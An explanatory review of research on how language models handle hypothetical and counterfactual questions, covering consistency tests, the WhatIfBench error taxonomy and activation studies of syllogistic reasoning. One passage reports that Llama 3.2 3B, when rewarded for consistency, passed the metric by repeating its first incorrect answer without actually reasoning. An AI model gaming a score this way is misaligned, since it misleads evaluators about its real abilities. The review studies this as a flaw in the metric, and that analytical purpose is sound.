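A test of hypothetical reasoning normally needs correct answers to compare against, and these are expensive to produce. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, avoid this by asking a model to change a question and then change it back. They call the method double counterfactual consistency. If $T$ marks whether the question is in its original form (0) or altered (1), and $Z$ is everything else in it, the model gives three answers:

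$$\hat Y(0,Z) \xrightarrow{\text{alter}} \hat Y(1,Z) \xrightarrow{\text{restore}} \hat Y'(0,Z), \qquad \mathrm{DCC} = \mathbf{1}\{\hat Y(0,Z) = \hat Y'(0,Z)\}.$$

The score is 1 if the first and third answers match and 0 otherwise. In one example, Pamela uses an ounce of sunscreen for every hour outdoors, spends four hours a day outdoors for eight days and buys eight-ounce bottles, so she needs four. Qwen3 8B altered the question so that she applied sunscreen every two hours, and correctly got two bottles. When restoring the original question, it changed the interval back to one hour but also doubled the bottle size. It got two again instead of four, so it scored 0.

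Lin's team illustrate the problem with "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" The expected answer is presumably no, since a prime is divisible only by itself and 1. But 6 is two times three, so this premise, unlike one that moves a tower, can't hold while the rest of arithmetic stays unchanged. Answering "no" keeps the definition of a prime but gives up the fact that 6 is two times three, while answering "yes" does the reverse.

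The tests used school mathematics, competition mathematics and short computer programs, with six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. Most models were accurate more often than they were consistent on school mathematics, but the reverse was generally true on the programs. Lin's team suspect that models have partly memorised the school problems. They also used the test as a filter, sampling new responses until the first and last answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This raised accuracy on school problems with an added condition, but gave mixed results on altered programs, where mainly the Llama models improved.

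Consistency is weak evidence that a model reasoned correctly from the altered premise, because the score doesn't depend on the middle answer. A model could pass by answering the original question twice. Llama 3.2 3B did something similar after the researchers rewarded it for consistency and trained it for longer than usual. In its third answer, it reasoned that the result should be a random number, then repeated the incorrect 55 from its first answer. The test compares only written answers, although Lin's team say it measures whether a model internally represents the causes in a problem. The sunscreen problem also doesn't contradict anything a model has stored, so a model can follow the changes without overriding memory.

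### Long what-if questions

The strongest models now answer most short hypothetical questions correctly. On IfQA, a 2023 set of questions with a false presupposition and a fixed answer, six frontier models got between 89.7% and 93.0% right. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *The Illusion of What If*, alongside WhatIfBench, their set of 220 open questions such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" They gathered the questions from sites such as Quora and an alternate history forum. These questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers grade the explanation.

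GPT-5.4 scores each answer in two ways. It breaks the answer into claims, lists the causal links between them, and calculates the share of links that the answer explicitly supports. It also grades the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as staying faithful to the premise. The final score is the average of the two on a scale of 100.

The researchers also labelled the faults in weak answers (those that scored below 60). An answer can depart from the premise (premise drift), leave a causal link missing or unsupported (causal gap), lose continuity over a long sequence of consequences (broken chain), or lack detail about how one thing leads to another. One answer can have several faults.

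| Model | WhatIfBench score | Premise drift | Causal gap | Broken chain | Missing mechanism | IfQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 14.5% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 18.8% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 30.3% | 60.6% | 41.3% | 34.9% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.3 | 38.8% | 61.9% | 47.0% | 47.8% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 35.5% | 70.3% | 37.0% | 29.7% | 90.4% |
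| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 38.8% | 59.9% | 55.3% | 57.2% | 93.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 38.6% | 66.5% | 48.7% | 48.1% | 89.7% |

Premise drift is the fault closest to a knowledge conflict, and it is much less common than causal gaps in every model. Most errors therefore seem to come from working out consequences over many steps rather than from falling back on facts about the actual world. An answer can also drift from its premise without falling back on stored facts, for example by exaggerating the premise.

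The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the first half measures whether an answer supports its own causal links, not whether those links would hold in reality, and the paper reports no score for human-written answers. The ranking looks more reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the six models in the same order when it replaced GPT-5.4 as the grader, and the final scores correlated at 0.83 with those of human graders, whose own scores correlated at 0.94 with each other.

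### What happens in the activations

None of these four studies examined a model's activations, so their explanations, such as reliance on word cues or interference from stored facts that contradict the premise, are inferences from outputs. No published study appears to have measured activations while a model combined a false premise with a fact from memory. The closest work is on syllogisms, where the prompt contains both premises, so the model needs no stored fact to reach the conclusion.

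In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) used prompts such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are". The correct next word is "blond"; "people" would be a wrong answer that repeats the first premise. They began with prompts that had letters in place of words, and used activation patching on GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. The early layers favour repeating the first premise. An attention head in layer 11 then lowers the logit of the repeated middle term ("people" in the example), and later heads move the remaining term to the final position.

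Like the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 small, this mechanism doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so it can produce a valid conclusion from a false premise without representing the premise as true. When real words replaced the letters, the same heads were still necessary, but other heads that carry knowledge about the world also affected the answer. The researchers found similar suppression in Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, though the heads contributed in more complicated ways in larger models.

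The second study compares two directions in the activations. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models whether 1,280 syllogisms were valid. "Some dogs are cats", for instance, follows from "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs". It is false in the world but true given the premises. This is the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B when it answered without writing out its reasoning:

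| | Conclusion true in the world | Conclusion false in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Real-world truth changed accuracy by 39 points for valid arguments and 31 for invalid ones. The study uses the average, 0.35, to measure how much plausibility affects judgments of validity, where 0 would mean no effect.

The researchers then computed two difference-of-means directions in the later layers, where steering works. One separated "valid" from "invalid", and the other separated "true" from "false" on the conclusions alone. The cosine similarity between them was about 0.5 to 0.6. Directions for two unrelated judgments, such as whether a request is harmful, were nearly perpendicular to the validity direction. Adding or subtracting the truth direction changed many judgments of validity, and steering with the validity direction also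 changed judgments of truth. Models whose truth and validity directions were more similar tended to be more biased by plausibility.

These models represent "follows from the premises" and "holds in the world" differently, but the two representations overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training data, because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises. Some of it may come from the words of the answers, because the team read the activations just before the model answered and sorted them by the answer it gave, and "true" is closer in meaning to "valid" than to "harmless".

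Writing out its reasoning reduced Qwen2.5-32B's bias from 0.35 to 0.10. Across all the models, however, the two directions were about as similar with written reasoning as without it, so their similarity cannot explain why written reasoning helps a model accept a conclusion that contradicts its knowledge.
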